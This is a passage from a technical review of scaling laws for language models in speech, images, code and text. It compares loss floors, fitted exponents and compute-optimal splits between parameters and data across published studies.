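Multiplying E by the number of tokens per second puts the speech fits on a common scale.

| Fit | Tokens per second | E per token | E per second | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuervo and Marxer | 25 | 1.73 | 43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Aghajanyan and colleagues | 50 | 3.02 | 151 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 40 | 4.36 | 174 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Manakul and colleagues | 100 | 3.169 | 317 | 0.684 | 0.439 |

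The floor of 43 nats per second is probably too high. Cuervo and Marxer's tokeniser makes 25 labels per second, but their 160,000 hours of speech came to 10.89 billion tokens, or 19 per second. They probably merged consecutive repeats of a label, which is common in this kind of work, though they don't mention it. At 19 tokens per second the floor is about 33 nats per second, and that figure leaves out most of the information about how long each sound lasts.

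Aghajanyan and colleagues apparently kept repeated labels, since they quote a rate of 548 bits per second, the maximum for 50 labels per second from a list of 2,000. Their speech data has no transcripts either. The bigger problem is that their constants are probably perplexities, not losses in nats. If so, the speech constant of 3.02 corresponds to a loss of 1.11 nats per label, and the floor is 55 nats per second instead of 151.

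Manakul and colleagues can't have merged repeats, because they got 125 billion tokens from about 305,000 hours of speech, which is more than 100 per second. Their loss also includes transcripts, at about four text tokens per second. The floor for the audio alone is 317 nats per second if a transcript token is as hard to predict as an audio code, and 330 if the transcripts add nothing to the loss. Khandelwal and colleagues' loss includes transcripts too, and the same assumptions give a floor of 174 to 192 nats per second. They probably didn't merge repeats either, because a codec needs every code to rebuild the sound.

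With these corrections, the floors are roughly 33, 55, 180 and 320 nats per second, and they rise with the amount of acoustic detail in the tokens. The words alone would account for about 7 nats per second, assuming four text tokens per second and the refitted Chinchilla value of 1.82 nats per token. This figure is rough because the Chinchilla models were trained on web pages and books rather than transcripts. Still, most of what these speech models have to predict is clearly not the choice of words.

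Even the way a codec is trained can change the loss by several nats. *LLM-Codec* (2026) compares ordinary codecs with one trained to produce codes that a language model can predict. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, models had perplexities of 148,000 to 160,000 (about 12 nats per token) with the ordinary codecs and 4,617 (8.4 nats) with the new one. However, a perplexity of 150,000 is so high that the models using ordinary codecs may have learned almost nothing. One of them scored 49.4% on a test of acoustic consistency where guessing gives 50%.

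### Image floors in nats per image

The natural unit for images is the whole image. Per image, the long code that Henighan and colleagues used for 64-by-64 photographs had a floor three times as high as the short code's (3,144 nats compared with 1,021), although its floor per token was lower. Most of this difference comes from the capacity of the codes, because a longer code can hold more detail for the model to predict. Uniform guessing would give a loss of 2,129 nats per image for the short code and 7,098 for the long one, so the floors are 48% and 44% of those losses.

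As with speech, the irreducible loss for images depends on what information the tokens preserve. If a tokeniser gave every photograph the same code, the irreducible loss would be zero.

### Do the exponents avoid this problem?

They do if only the unit changes. Suppose a tokeniser makes c tokens per second. Multiplying the loss by c gives nats per second:

cL = cE + cA/N^α + cB/D^β

If we also count the training data in seconds, S, then D = cS and the last term becomes c^(1−β)B/S^β. E, A and B have changed, but α and β have not. For Cuervo and Marxer's fit at 19 tokens per second, E goes from 1.73 to 33, A from 13.9 to 264, and B from 39.8 to 373, while α stays at 0.25 and β at 0.24.

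A new tokeniser also changes the prediction task, including how much speech or text fits in the context window, and it can change N. For example, going from 500 labels to 5,000 would add at least 2.3 million embedding parameters to Cuervo and Marxer's smallest model, which has 20 million in total.

The exponents in the speech table vary accordingly, with α ranging from 0.25 to 0.68, a wider range than Khandelwal and colleagues found between text, vision and audio. β is larger than α in their audio fit but smaller in Manakul and colleagues' fit. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that their mixture-of-experts design and more carefully filtered data explain the difference, but they tested neither explanation. The two teams also used different tokenisers.

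### Regrouping the same speech

Cuervo and Marxer ran the most direct test of how a tokeniser affects the exponents. They grouped common strings of their HuBERT labels into a vocabulary of 5,000 pieces, using a procedure similar in purpose to byte-pair encoding. This reduced 10.89 billion tokens to 6.31 billion without discarding anything, since each piece can be expanded back into its labels. They hoped that fitting more speech into the context window would help the models follow stories.

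They trained models of up to 309 million parameters on the regrouped speech and refitted the formula. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published constants, assuming a 309-million-parameter model trained once on all the speech.

| | Original labels | Regrouped labels |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.73 | 1.42 |
| α | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| β | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.87 |
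| Loss saved by doubling the parameters | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Loss saved by doubling the data | 0.024 | 0.025 |

At face value, regrouping alone cut α by 40% and β by a third. These changes are as large as many of the differences that papers attribute to modality.

Yet the gains from scale hardly changed. What this means depends on the unit of the regrouped loss, which Cuervo and Marxer don't state. If the unit were nats per regrouped piece, regrouping would have cut the loss from 38 nats per second of speech to about 20. Regrouping adds no information, so it is very unlikely to halve the loss per second. Cuervo and Marxer probably divided the loss by the number of original labels, in which case the two columns are in the same unit and the two sets of models improved at nearly the same rate.

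The exponents would then differ mainly because the floors do. With a lower floor, more of the loss counts as reducible, and a smaller exponent gives the same improvement. The refits of the Chinchilla data showed the same trade-off. But the true floor should be almost the same for both versions because they contain the same labels, though the longer context could lower it a little. At least one of the fitted floors is therefore probably wrong, and so are the exponents fitted with it.

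The experiment shows that fitted exponents can change a great deal when only the tokeniser changes, but not how much of the change is real. The sets of runs also differed, since the largest original model had 823 million parameters. Refitting both sets with a single shared floor per label would be an easy way to find out more.

Cuervo and Marxer say in one place that the loss on regrouped speech scales similarly with compute, and in another that it scales better, so the lower exponents did not mean slower progress. But the models' linguistic ability did suffer. Scores on Story Cloze, the test of story endings, did not seem to improve with compute, and Cuervo and Marxer had no explanation. *Scaling Spoken Language Models with Syllabic Speech Tokenization* (2025) takes this result as a sign that grouping labels by frequency is a poor way to shorten speech, and studies tokens about the length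 of a syllable instead.

### Better speech units

More recent evidence comes from *GSLM2* (2026), which measures how quickly errors on language tests fall as the hours of training speech increase. Counting hours instead of tokens makes the amounts of data comparable between tokenisers. The fitted formula is

error = a/H^γ

where H is the number of hours. (The paper uses N for hours.) Two changes together raised the average γ by 0.021. Switching from speech units called SpidR to an improved version, SpidR 2.0, accounted for 0.016 of this, and modelling several streams of units at once for the other 0.005.

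On a logarithmic scale, the advantage of the better units more than doubled, from 0.048 with the least data to 0.103 with the most. A better tokeniser can therefore make a model improve faster as data increases, as well as perform better with little data. A text model still improved faster than the speech models, with a γ of 0.073.

These exponents describe test errors and come from a formula without a floor, so they can't be compared with α or β. They also depend heavily on the test. For the final speech model, γ was 0.116 on Topic Cloze, where the model has to keep to the subject of a story, and only 0.044 on telling real words from invented ones. That difference is more than four times the effect of the new units.

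Neither experiment isolates the effect of the number of tokens per second. Manakul and colleagues leave its effect on the exponents to future work. A team could test this by training the same codec at several token rates, keeping the quality of the reconstructed sound roughly equal, and fitting the loss formula to each version using the same model sizes and hours of speech.

### Possible remedies

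#### Measuring loss per byte, second or image

For text and code, researchers usually solve this by reporting loss in bits per byte. This unit doesn't depend on the vocabulary, because every ordinary text tokeniser preserves the file exactly. Two models can then be compared fairly on the same text, even if one uses three times as many tokens.

Nats per second or per image don't work as well, because most speech and image tokenisers discard information. A recording with 16,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample takes 256,000 bits per second, while Aghajanyan and colleagues' labels can carry at most 548 bits per second. (They give the original rate as 64,000, which doesn't match their stated sampling rate and bit depth.) A low loss per second may mean that the model predicts speech well or that the tokeniser left little information to predict.

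A fair comparison of two speech tokenisers would also need a measure of what each one preserves, such as how accurately a speech recogniser transcribes the reconstructed audio. Even with that measure, a second of speech and a photograph have no common unit of content. Researchers could express both losses in bits per byte of the original file, but the results would depend on the audio's sampling rate and the photograph's resolution.

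#### Using only the reducible loss

Subtracting E adds the error in E to every comparison, even though it seems to solve this problem. In the regrouping experiment, the predicted losses (1.99 and 1.87) differed by 6%, while the reducible losses (0.26 and 0.45) differed by more than 70%.

The reduction in loss from a given increase in scale is safer to compare, because E cancels when one loss is subtracted from another. Doubling a model of 309 million parameters lowers the loss by about 0.3 nats per second of speech in Cuervo and Marxer's fit, and by about 13 in Manakul and colleagues'. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a reduction of about 0.5 nats per second for text, at four tokens per second.

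These numbers can be used to compare savings in compression, but not gains in understanding. Manakul and colleagues' models save about 40 times as many nats per second as Cuervo and Marxer's, but their grammar scores barely improved with scale, so most of the savings must come from predicting the sound.

#### Predicting exponents from compressibility

One proposal is to predict the exponents from the data, before training any models, using the file-compression program gzip. In 2024, Rohan Pandey trained language models on artificial languages of varying complexity and found that gzip's compression ratio predicted how the fitted scaling law changed. If this held for every modality, a team could estimate the exponents for a new tokeniser in minutes.

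In Henighan and colleagues' fits, dividing the loss floor by the loss from uniform guessing gives a rough estimate of how far an ideal compressor could shrink each stream of tokens. Gzip would shrink them less, since it works mainly by finding repeated strings.

| Data | Floor as a share of uniform guessing | α |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 56% | 0.24 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 48% | 0.22 |
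| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 40% | 0.13 |
| Images, short code | 48% | 0.13 |
| Images, long code | 44% | 0.14 |
| Video, short code | 12% | 0.24 |

Among the pixel images, more compressible data has a lower exponent. This pattern doesn't hold for the other kinds of data. Images of 16 by 16 pixels and images in the short code are equally compressible, but their exponents are 0.22 and 0.13. Video is by far the most compressible but has the same exponent as the least compressible images. Six values are too few to rule out a more complicated relationship, but compressibility alone doesn't predict these exponents.

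#### Translating one loss into another

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, avoid comparing constants directly. They pair models that have the same number of parameters and the same number of training tokens but learned from different data sets, then relate the two losses by a shifted power law:

L₁ = K(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

E₀ and E₁ are the loss floors from separate scaling laws for the two data sets, so the relation has only two new constants, K and κ. If κ is 1, the reducible losses stay in proportion. If κ is 1.13, halving the reducible loss on the first data set multiplies the reducible loss on the second by 0.46, so the second falls slightly faster.

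They tested this on six data sets, with models of 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters. κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13, and both extremes came from comparing StarCoder (code) with SlimPajama (general text). K ranged from 0.55 to 1.72. The relation also predicted the losses of models with 3.3 billion parameters, trained with 20 times the compute of the largest models used in the fit.

Reusing a scaling law fitted to one data set can save a lot of training when fitting a law for another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues did this with only eight models trained on the new data set, and the resulting law was almost as accurate as one fitted to 88 models. This would be very useful for speech, where data is scarce, but all six of their data sets were text or code.

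Published exponents give some idea of whether the relation could extend further. Raising the reducible loss to the power κ multiplies both exponents by κ, so α and β should change by the same factor between data sets.

| Change | Ratio of the α values | Ratio of the β values |
|---|---|---|
| Text to vision, Khandelwal and colleagues | 1.47 | 1.50 |
| Text to audio, Khandelwal and colleagues | 0.94 | 1.53 |
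| Text to speech labels, Cuervo and Marxer | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Original to regrouped labels, Cuervo and Marxer | 0.60 | 0.67 |

(For text, Cuervo and Marxer use constants from an earlier study, with both exponents at 0.35.)

Three of the four pairs are close to proportional, though their κ would be well outside the range that Brandfonbrener and colleagues observed. Text to audio doesn't fit, but the errors in those exponents are large enough that the mismatch could be chance. An easier way to test the relation is to compare how each modality should split compute between N and D. If one loss always falls when the other does, the same combination of N and D is best for both data sets at any compute budget, so two modalities that need different splits can't follow the relation exactly.

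It also relies on the estimated floors E₀ and E₁, so errors in them carry over. A floor can depend on the training data as well as the test data. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested models on data unlike their training data, the estimated floor was sometimes much higher than for models trained directly on the test domain.

*Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly keeps the floor and data exponent from a source domain (1.487 and 0.323) fixed when fitting a new domain. Its experiments include images and speech as well as text, but the image and speech models are not next-token predictors, so success with them would not show that α and β carry over between the models discussed here.

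### Which comparisons are sound?

The safest comparison needs no fitted constants: it is between losses measured on the same files, in bits per byte, with tokenisers that preserve the files exactly. For speech and images, comparing two models that share a tokeniser is just as safe.

Floors must be converted to a common unit, such as nats per second, before they can be compared, and even then the comparison is between token streams. The conversion is still worth doing because it can expose mistakes. For example, the two floors in the regrouping experiment look unremarkable until they are converted to nats per second.

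Exponents can be compared if both fits use loss rather than perplexity, count parameters the same way and treat the floor, E, the same way. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that fits in one variable dramatically underestimate the exponents when they leave out E. Henighan and colleagues' summary of their fits gives 0.070 for language, from a formula without a floor, and 0.13 to 0.24 for images, from formulas with one. The lower number for language therefore doesn't mean that language models benefit less from size. When the fits match, a difference in exponents is evidence about the data, tokeniser and model together. Attributing it to the modality would require fits with several tokenisers per modality, which none of these studies did.

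A or B can't be meaningfully compared on its own, even within one modality. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* reports two Chinchilla fits to models trained on Wikipedia. A was 4.26 million in the fit to runs with nearly the same ratio of tokens to parameters, and 239 in the fit to runs with a range of ratios.

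## Do different modalities need different splits of compute between parameters and data?

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on few tokens or a smaller model on many. The Chinchilla formula gives the split with the lowest loss and how that split should change as the budget grows. Splits are easier than losses to compare between modalities, because neither the loss floor E nor the unit of loss affects the split.

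### Finding the best split

Training compute is C = 6ND, so choosing the model size N at a given budget also fixes the amount of data, D = C/(6N). The loss then depends on N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

A slightly bigger model has a smaller model term but a larger data term, because it leaves less compute for data. At the best size the two effects cancel. Setting the slope of L to zero gives

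αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives the best size, and the best amount of data follows:

N = G(C/6)^a, where a = β/(α + β)

D = (1/G)(C/6)^b, where b = α/(α + β)

The constant G is (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The exponents a and b add up to 1, because N times D has to equal C/6.

A high α is a reason to put more compute into data, although people often read it as a reason to put more into parameters. It means that the loss falls steeply as the model grows, so a modest increase in size removes much of the model term and leaves the data term as the larger one. Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, so that a is 1/3 and b is 2/3. With 1,000 times the compute, the best model is 10 times as large and trains on 100 times as much data. Both terms then shrink by a factor of about 3.2, which is 10^0.5 for the model term and 100^0.25 for the data term.

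The exponents describe growth with compute, while G sets the starting point. Manakul and colleagues estimate that their audio models need about 13 tokens per parameter at 10²⁰ operations and 58 at 10²³. So audio starts below the usual 20 for text, but its need for data grows faster. For code, the measured optimum near 150 tokens per parameter applies to only one budget, so it doesn't give an exponent.

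Raising the sum of the two shrinking terms to a positive power does not change a, because the same N and D still minimise it. Using perplexity instead of loss does not change a either, because perplexity is lowest exactly where the loss is lowest. The splits implied by Aghajanyan and colleagues' fits are therefore comparable with those from other studies, even though their exponents probably describe perplexity.

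### From 0.7 to 0.5

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the best size for a text model grows with compute, C, as C^0.73. With ten times the compute, the best model would have 5.4 times the parameters but train on only 1.9 times the data. Later that year, Henighan and colleagues reported a similar result for other kinds of data.

| Data | a |
|---|---|
| Text (from Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.73 |
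| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.64 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.75 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.65 |
| Images, short code | 0.64 |
| Images, long code | 0.70 |
| Captions followed by images | 0.70 |
| Images followed by captions | 0.72 |
| Video | 0.71 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.69 |

Henighan and colleagues called the exponents "nearly universal" and concluded that data should grow only as about N^0.4, where N is the number of parameters. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods put a, the exponent relating the best model size to compute, at 0.46 to 0.50 for text, and the corrected fit to their runs gives 0.51. With a million times the compute, the best text model would be 24,000 times as large according to Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 and 1,000 times as large if a is 0.5.

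Researchers now attribute most of this to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and ran their experiments. Pearce and Song found that leaving embeddings out of N lowers the parameter count by a larger share in small models, which makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues had pointed to the learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues took losses from partway through long runs, which makes short training look worse than it is. The best runs at low budgets are short, so the apparent optimum there shifts towards smaller models trained for longer. The shift is smaller at high budgets, so the best model size again seems to grow too fast with compute.

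This second explanation is disputed. In 2024, Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed the discrepancy without matching the learning rate's decline to the length of each run. They did this by counting the computation in the model's last layer, shortening the warm-up at the start of training, and tuning the optimiser's settings for each model size.

Henighan and colleagues used Kaplan's approach, so the agreement between modalities may partly come from shared errors. Their image, video and mathematics models were also nearly identical apart from sequence length. Embeddings can't be the main source of error for pixels, which need a vocabulary of only 256 colour values. But using losses from partway through training affects the results for every modality. When Yan and colleagues used separate runs for images of 32 by 32 pixels, they got an exponent of 0.55 instead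 of 0.65. They also used one token per pixel instead of three, so the drop may not be entirely due to the method.

The exponents also agreed less closely than "nearly universal" suggests. They ranged from 0.64 to 0.75 across three sizes of the same photographs, and a difference of 0.11 changes the best model size by a factor of 4.6 over a millionfold increase in compute.

### What later studies found

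More recent estimates vary far more, and three studies add new kinds of evidence. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured text and images in the same models. *LAION-AUDIO-XL* (Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues, 2026) judged audio models by test scores instead of loss. *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimated the split for text in two ways from one set of runs.

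The table gives a for each study. Where the method is "formula", the value is β/(α + β), using the fitted exponents.

| Study | Method | Text | Code | Speech or audio | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Three methods | 0.46–0.50 | – | – | – |
| Refit of the Chinchilla runs | Formula | 0.51 | – | – | – |
| Aghajanyan and colleagues | Formula | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
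| Luo and colleagues | Formula | – | 0.38 | – | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Formula | – | 0.76 | – | – |
| Cuervo and Marxer | Formula | – | – | 0.49 | – |
| Manakul and colleagues | IsoFLOP | – | – | 0.37 | – |
| Manakul and colleagues | Formula | – | – | 0.39 | – |
| Ramapuram and colleagues | Formula with outer exponent | – | – | 0.59 | – |
| Wijngaard and colleagues | Lowest test error | – | – | 0.41 | – |
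| Yan and colleagues (32 × 32 pixels) | IsoFLOP | – | – | – | 0.55 |
| Liang and colleagues | IsoFLOP | – | – | – | 0.57 |
| Tong and colleagues, ordinary models | IsoFLOP | 0.47 | – | – | 0.37 |
| Tong and colleagues, MoE | IsoFLOP | 0.41 | – | – | 0.36 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Formula | 0.50 | – | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Wu and colleagues | IsoFLOP | 0.65 | – | – | – |
| Wu and colleagues | Lowest training curve | 0.58 | – | – | – |

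The values run from 0.41 to 0.65 for text and from 0.37 to 0.62 for speech and audio, so the two ranges are almost equally wide. Code has the widest range, though it has only three estimates. Comparing one text study with one audio study could suggest that audio needs relatively more data, relatively more parameters, or the same split as text, depending on the studies chosen.

Studies that measure several modalities in the same way also disagree, though they should be more reliable. Speech has a lower a than text in Aghajanyan and colleagues' fits, so its data should grow faster, but it has a higher a than text in Khandelwal and colleagues' fits.

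### Audio: more data or bigger models?

The clearest conflict is between Manakul and colleagues, whose IsoFLOP runs gave a = 0.367 and b = 0.579, and Khandelwal and colleagues, who found a = 0.62 and b = 0.38. For ten times the compute, the optimal split uses 2.3 times the parameters and 3.8 times the data under the first pair of exponents, but 4.2 times the parameters and 2.4 times the data under the second.

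Manakul and colleagues' exponents add up to 0.946 instead of 1. They fitted one set of parabolas to find the best N at each budget and another to find the best D. If C were exactly 6ND and both sets were accurate, the two optima would multiply to C/6. Over the hundredfold range of budgets in the experiment, their product grew about 22% less than it should have, which is a fairly small error. Rescaling the exponents to add up to 1 gives a = 0.388, very close to the 0.391 from their fit of the Chinchilla formula. But both estimates come from the same 64 models, and the formula's predictions for larger runs were too high, so their agreement doesn't mean that 0.39 will hold at larger scales.

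Khandelwal and colleagues' a of 0.62 depends on a β of 0.52 for audio, and that β had a standard deviation of about 0.17 across their refits. Lowering β by one standard deviation reduces a to 0.52.

How they count parameters also matters, because their N includes every expert, while training compute depends mainly on the active parameters. Counting only active parameters raises each α by about a quarter and lowers a to 0.44 for text, 0.45 for vision and 0.57 for audio. Audio still favours parameters more than text does, but also using the lower β would reduce its a to 0.47.

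Wijngaard and colleagues' results seem to support a data-heavy split, with a = 0.405 and b = 0.583. However, their models are contrastive, which means they learn to match recordings with captions instead of predicting the next token. One network turns the recording into a list of numbers, another does the same for the caption, and training brings the lists for matching pairs closer together.

The experiment used models of 27 million to 340 million parameters and up to about a billion training samples, drawn from 365 million captioned recordings. For each compute budget, Wijngaard and colleagues picked the run with the lowest average error on 30 tests of speech, music and other sounds. They then fitted power laws to the model size and number of samples in these runs as functions of compute.

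Five of the eight winning runs were at the edge of the tested range. At the three lowest budgets, the smallest model won, so an even smaller one might have done better. At the two highest, the winner used the maximum number of samples, and a smaller model might have won with more samples. Both limits make the estimated sizes too large. This lowers the exponent a at low budgets and raises it at high budgets, so the errors partly cancel, to an unknown extent. Wijngaard and colleagues call the exponents "indicative rather than definitive".

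With test error, a different mix of tests could also favour a different split, because scores on the sound tests stopped improving partway through the range of compute while speech and music scores kept rising. D counts whole recordings of up to 30 seconds instead of tokens, so the similarity to Manakul and colleagues' exponents could be a coincidence.

### Text and images in the same models

Tong and colleagues at Meta and New York University trained transformers from scratch on text and visual data together. The models predict text one token at a time, with the usual cross-entropy loss. For images, they use flow matching, a form of diffusion. A fixed network called SigLIP 2 first turns each image into 256 lists of numbers. The researchers mix these with random noise, and the models predict the direction from the noise to the clean version. The loss is the squared error of that prediction.

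A squared error and a loss in nats can't be compared directly, but finding the best split of compute between parameters and data requires only the model size with the lowest loss at each compute budget. Tong and colleagues used IsoFLOP analysis to find that size separately for each loss. Both scaling exponents come from jointly trained models, so differences in the network or the budgets can't explain the gap between them.

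In ordinary models, which use the same parameters for every token of a given modality, a was 0.47 for text and 0.37 for images. Text therefore needed a nearly even split between parameters and data, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' work, while images needed data to grow much faster than parameters.

A developer can't give one model the best amount of both text and image data. The best amount grows with parameter count N as N^(b/a), which is N^1.13 for text and N^1.70 for images, so the ideal ratio of image data to text data grows as N^0.57. Compared with its value at a billion parameters, that ratio is 14 times as large at 100 billion and 51 times as large at a trillion. The model must therefore be trained on too few images for its size or on much more text than it needs.

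These forecasts are fragile because b/a changes quickly with a. If a were 0.45 for text and 0.40 for images, the 51 would drop to about 7. The evidence supports the direction of the difference better than its size.

#### The effect of mixture-of-experts

Tong and colleagues repeated the experiment with MoE models that had 16 times as many experts as they used for each token. When only active parameters are counted, a fell to 0.41 for text and 0.36 for images, which halved the gap between the modalities from 0.10 to 0.05. By the same calculation, the relative need for image data would be about 10 times as large at a trillion active parameters as at a billion, instead of 51 times.

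Nearly all of this change was in text. MoE made text need data almost as much as images do, while images needed slightly more data than before. Tong and colleagues attribute this to language needing a lot of capacity, which extra experts provide without adding compute. In a separate MoE model, text did get more of the experts than images, even though training favored equal use of all experts.

Extra capacity alone doesn't explain a lower a within the Chinchilla formula. If every model has 16 times as many experts, its total size is larger by roughly the same factor at every scale. That would change A and the best size at a given budget, but not α or a. To lower a, the benefit of the extra experts would have to change with scale, which the formula doesn't include.

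One of Khandelwal and colleagues' explanations for their high audio exponent is that they used MoE models, while Manakul and colleagues used ordinary ones. Tong and colleagues' result counts against this, because they found that MoE moved the best split towards data for both text and images. To explain the high audio exponent, MoE would have to move the split a long way towards parameters. Audio could be different, but no one has tested both designs on it.

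#### Other image studies

Tong and colleagues' exponent of 0.37 is well below Liang and colleagues' 0.57, although both teams trained models to generate images by removing noise. Liang and colleagues trained only on captioned images, used a different encoding and had much smaller compute budgets. The encoding may matter a good deal. When Tong and colleagues added experts to a model that used the SigLIP 2 encoder, the image loss kept improving, but with the FLUX.1 encoder it levelled off. An exponent measured with one encoder may therefore not apply to another.

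Khandelwal and colleagues found an even split for vision, with a = 0.50, though the higher α in their appendix gives 0.47. Their vision loss also includes caption tokens. Converted to active parameters, their values are 0.44 for text and 0.45 for vision. Tong and colleagues found 0.41 for text and 0.36 for vision in MoE models, so the text values are close, but Khandelwal and colleagues' vision value is still well above Tong and colleagues'.

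### How precisely can researchers measure the split?

Wu and colleagues show how much the choice of method can matter. They trained mixture-of-experts (MoE) models of six sizes, with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, on text and images. The models take both as input but predict only text.

They estimated the best split for ordinary text from the same training curves in two ways. The first was a version of IsoFLOP analysis. For each compute budget, they fitted a parabola to the models' losses at the point where each had used that much compute, which gave a = 0.649. The second method took whichever of the six models had the lowest loss at each budget, which gave a = 0.578.

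They then repeated the training with every image replaced by blank padding, and the two estimation methods gave values of 0.645 and 0.578 for a. Removing all the visual content changed a by at most 0.004, while changing the estimation method changed it by about 0.07, a difference equal to most of the gap between text and images in Tong and colleagues' ordinary models.

Both values are also much higher than Hoffmann and colleagues' results for text. The experiment resembles Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 work in that N excludes embeddings and losses at the lower budgets were measured partway through long runs. If the learning rate was falling during those runs, these choices could have raised a for the same reasons as in 2020.

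The best split is hard to measure because the loss hardly changes near it. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, a one-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 2.53 nats. At the same compute, halving or doubling the model's size raises the loss by about 0.02 nats, or 1%. Small errors in the losses can therefore move the apparent optimum a long way. In an experiment whose compute budgets cover a hundredfold range, overestimating the best model size by 50% at the highest budget raises the fitted exponent a by about 0.09.

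A moderately wrong split does little harm when training a model near the fitted range, but extrapolation is riskier. If two teams agree on the best model size at 10²⁰ operations, but one uses a = 0.37 and the other 0.62, their recommended sizes will differ by a factor of ten at 10²⁴ operations.

### Does low information density make a modality data-hungry?

A common explanation for a low a is that each token carries little information, so the model needs more of them. Manakul and colleagues give this explanation for audio, which takes 100 tokens per second in their models, compared with about four for text. They cite DeepSeek, whose data exponent for text ranged from 0.42 to 0.55 depending on the quality of the data. DeepSeek interpreted higher exponents as a sign that the data contained less information. Wijngaard and colleagues suggest the same cause for their result, along with noise in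 recordings and captions from the web.

Taken literally, the explanation predicts the wrong direction for Manakul and colleagues' audio. Their fitted floor is 3.17 nats per token, compared with 1.82 for text in the refitted Chinchilla formula. If these floors are close to the true entropies, an audio token carries more information than a text token. For the explanation to hold, "information" would have to mean something narrower, such as the words being spoken. The words carry about 7 nats per second, so each of the 100 audio tokens per second would carry only 0.07 nats of that. But the loss counts every unpredictable detail of the sound, so it isn't obvious why the density of words should determine the split between parameters and data that minimises it.

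In the Chinchilla formula, sparse information can lower a only if it makes the data term fall more slowly relative to the model term. Making the data term larger is not enough. Suppose half the tokens in a data set taught the model nothing. Replacing D with D/2 in the data term would raise B but leave β, and therefore a, unchanged. With an even split, the best model would train on about 1.4 times as many tokens at every budget, but the token count would grow no faster as the budget increased.

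In some of the speech fits, a falls as the number of labels or codes per second rises, as expected. Cuervo and Marxer got a = 0.49 with about 20 labels per second, Aghajanyan and colleagues got 0.44 with 50 labels, and Manakul and colleagues got 0.37 to 0.39 with 100 codes. But Khandelwal and colleagues got 0.62 with 40 codes per second. They suggest that their filtered data has more information per token, which would favour larger models. If so, their text should favour parameters even more, since text packs far more words into each token than audio does, but its a was only 0.50.

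The results for code are also hard to explain. Code is very predictable, so the low a in Luo and colleagues' fit makes sense, and Aghajanyan and colleagues also found a lower a for code than for text. But Yang and colleagues' fit to seven programming languages gave an a of 0.76, though their loss included translation between languages.

Cuervo and Marxer's regrouping experiment is the closest thing to a controlled test. Each regrouped token carried about 1.7 times as much information on average as an original speech label. Both fitted exponents fell sharply, but *a* increased only from 0.49 to 0.52. The explanation predicts an increase, but this one is smaller than the difference between Wu and colleagues' two estimates from the same runs.

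## Does the formula hold when one model learns several modalities at once?

Separate Chinchilla fits for text, images and speech aren't enough to predict the losses of one model that learns all three. The formula has one N and one D, but in a mixed model the modalities share the N parameters, so training on images also changes parameters that process text. This can raise the losses, because the modalities compete for capacity, or lower them, because a caption carries information about its picture and a model that has read about dogs may need fewer photographs to learn what they look like. The formula needs extra terms for these effects, and researchers disagree about where to put them.

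### A law for two modalities

Aghajanyan and colleagues trained models on seven pairs of data sets, including speech with text and molecules with code. Half of the tokens came from each member of the pair. For every pair they fitted

L = ½[L₁(N, D₁) + L₂(N, D₂)] − M + A₁₂/N^α₁₂ + B₁₂/(D₁ + D₂)^β₁₂

(They write C instead of M, but C stands for compute here.)

The first part is the average of two ordinary Chinchilla formulas, one for each modality. It would be the whole formula if the modalities had no effect on each other. M is the largest reduction in loss that the model can get from information the two data sets share. The last two terms are the loss added by competition between the modalities, one for limited model size and one for limited training.

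The competition terms shrink with scale but M does not, so two modalities that compete in a small model can help each other in a large one. Suppose M lowers the loss by 0.10, and the competition terms raise it by a total of 0.20 in a small model and 0.08 in a large one. The small model's loss is then 0.10 above the average loss of two separate models, while the large model's is 0.02 below it.

Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where the benefit and harm of training on both modalities cancel out the competition barrier. At the barrier, one model with N parameters does as well as two separate models of that size, each trained on its own half of the data. Both options use the same training compute, but the developer stores one model instead of two.

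A constant gain is hard to justify for unpaired data. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that with unlimited parameters and unlimited data in one modality, a model has nothing left to learn from another, so M should be zero. They accept a constant gain only for paired data, such as recordings with transcripts, where one half helps to predict the other. The speech and text in the 2023 experiment came from separate collections. If Khandelwal and colleagues are right, a positive M for that speech and text reflects a gain at the scales tested that would disappear with unlimited parameters and data.

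### Did speech and text stop competing?

Many combinations of N and D lie on the competition barrier. For speech and text, Aghajanyan and colleagues calculated that the one requiring the least compute was 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. They tested this by training a 30-billion-parameter model on about 50 billion tokens, slightly beyond the predicted point. They also trained models of the same size on speech alone and text alone, and repeated the comparison at 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. They report that the 30-billion-parameter model crossed the barrier, as predicted.

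This was a real forecast, since the model was more than four times as large as any in the fit. But it covers only one of the seven pairs, and the measurement is hard to interpret. The researchers divided the average perplexity of the two separate models by the perplexity of the mixed model, so a ratio above 1 means that the mixed model is better. In the caption of their graph, they describe a ratio below 1 as success, probably by mistake, since they also report that the mixed model clearly outperformed the separate ones.

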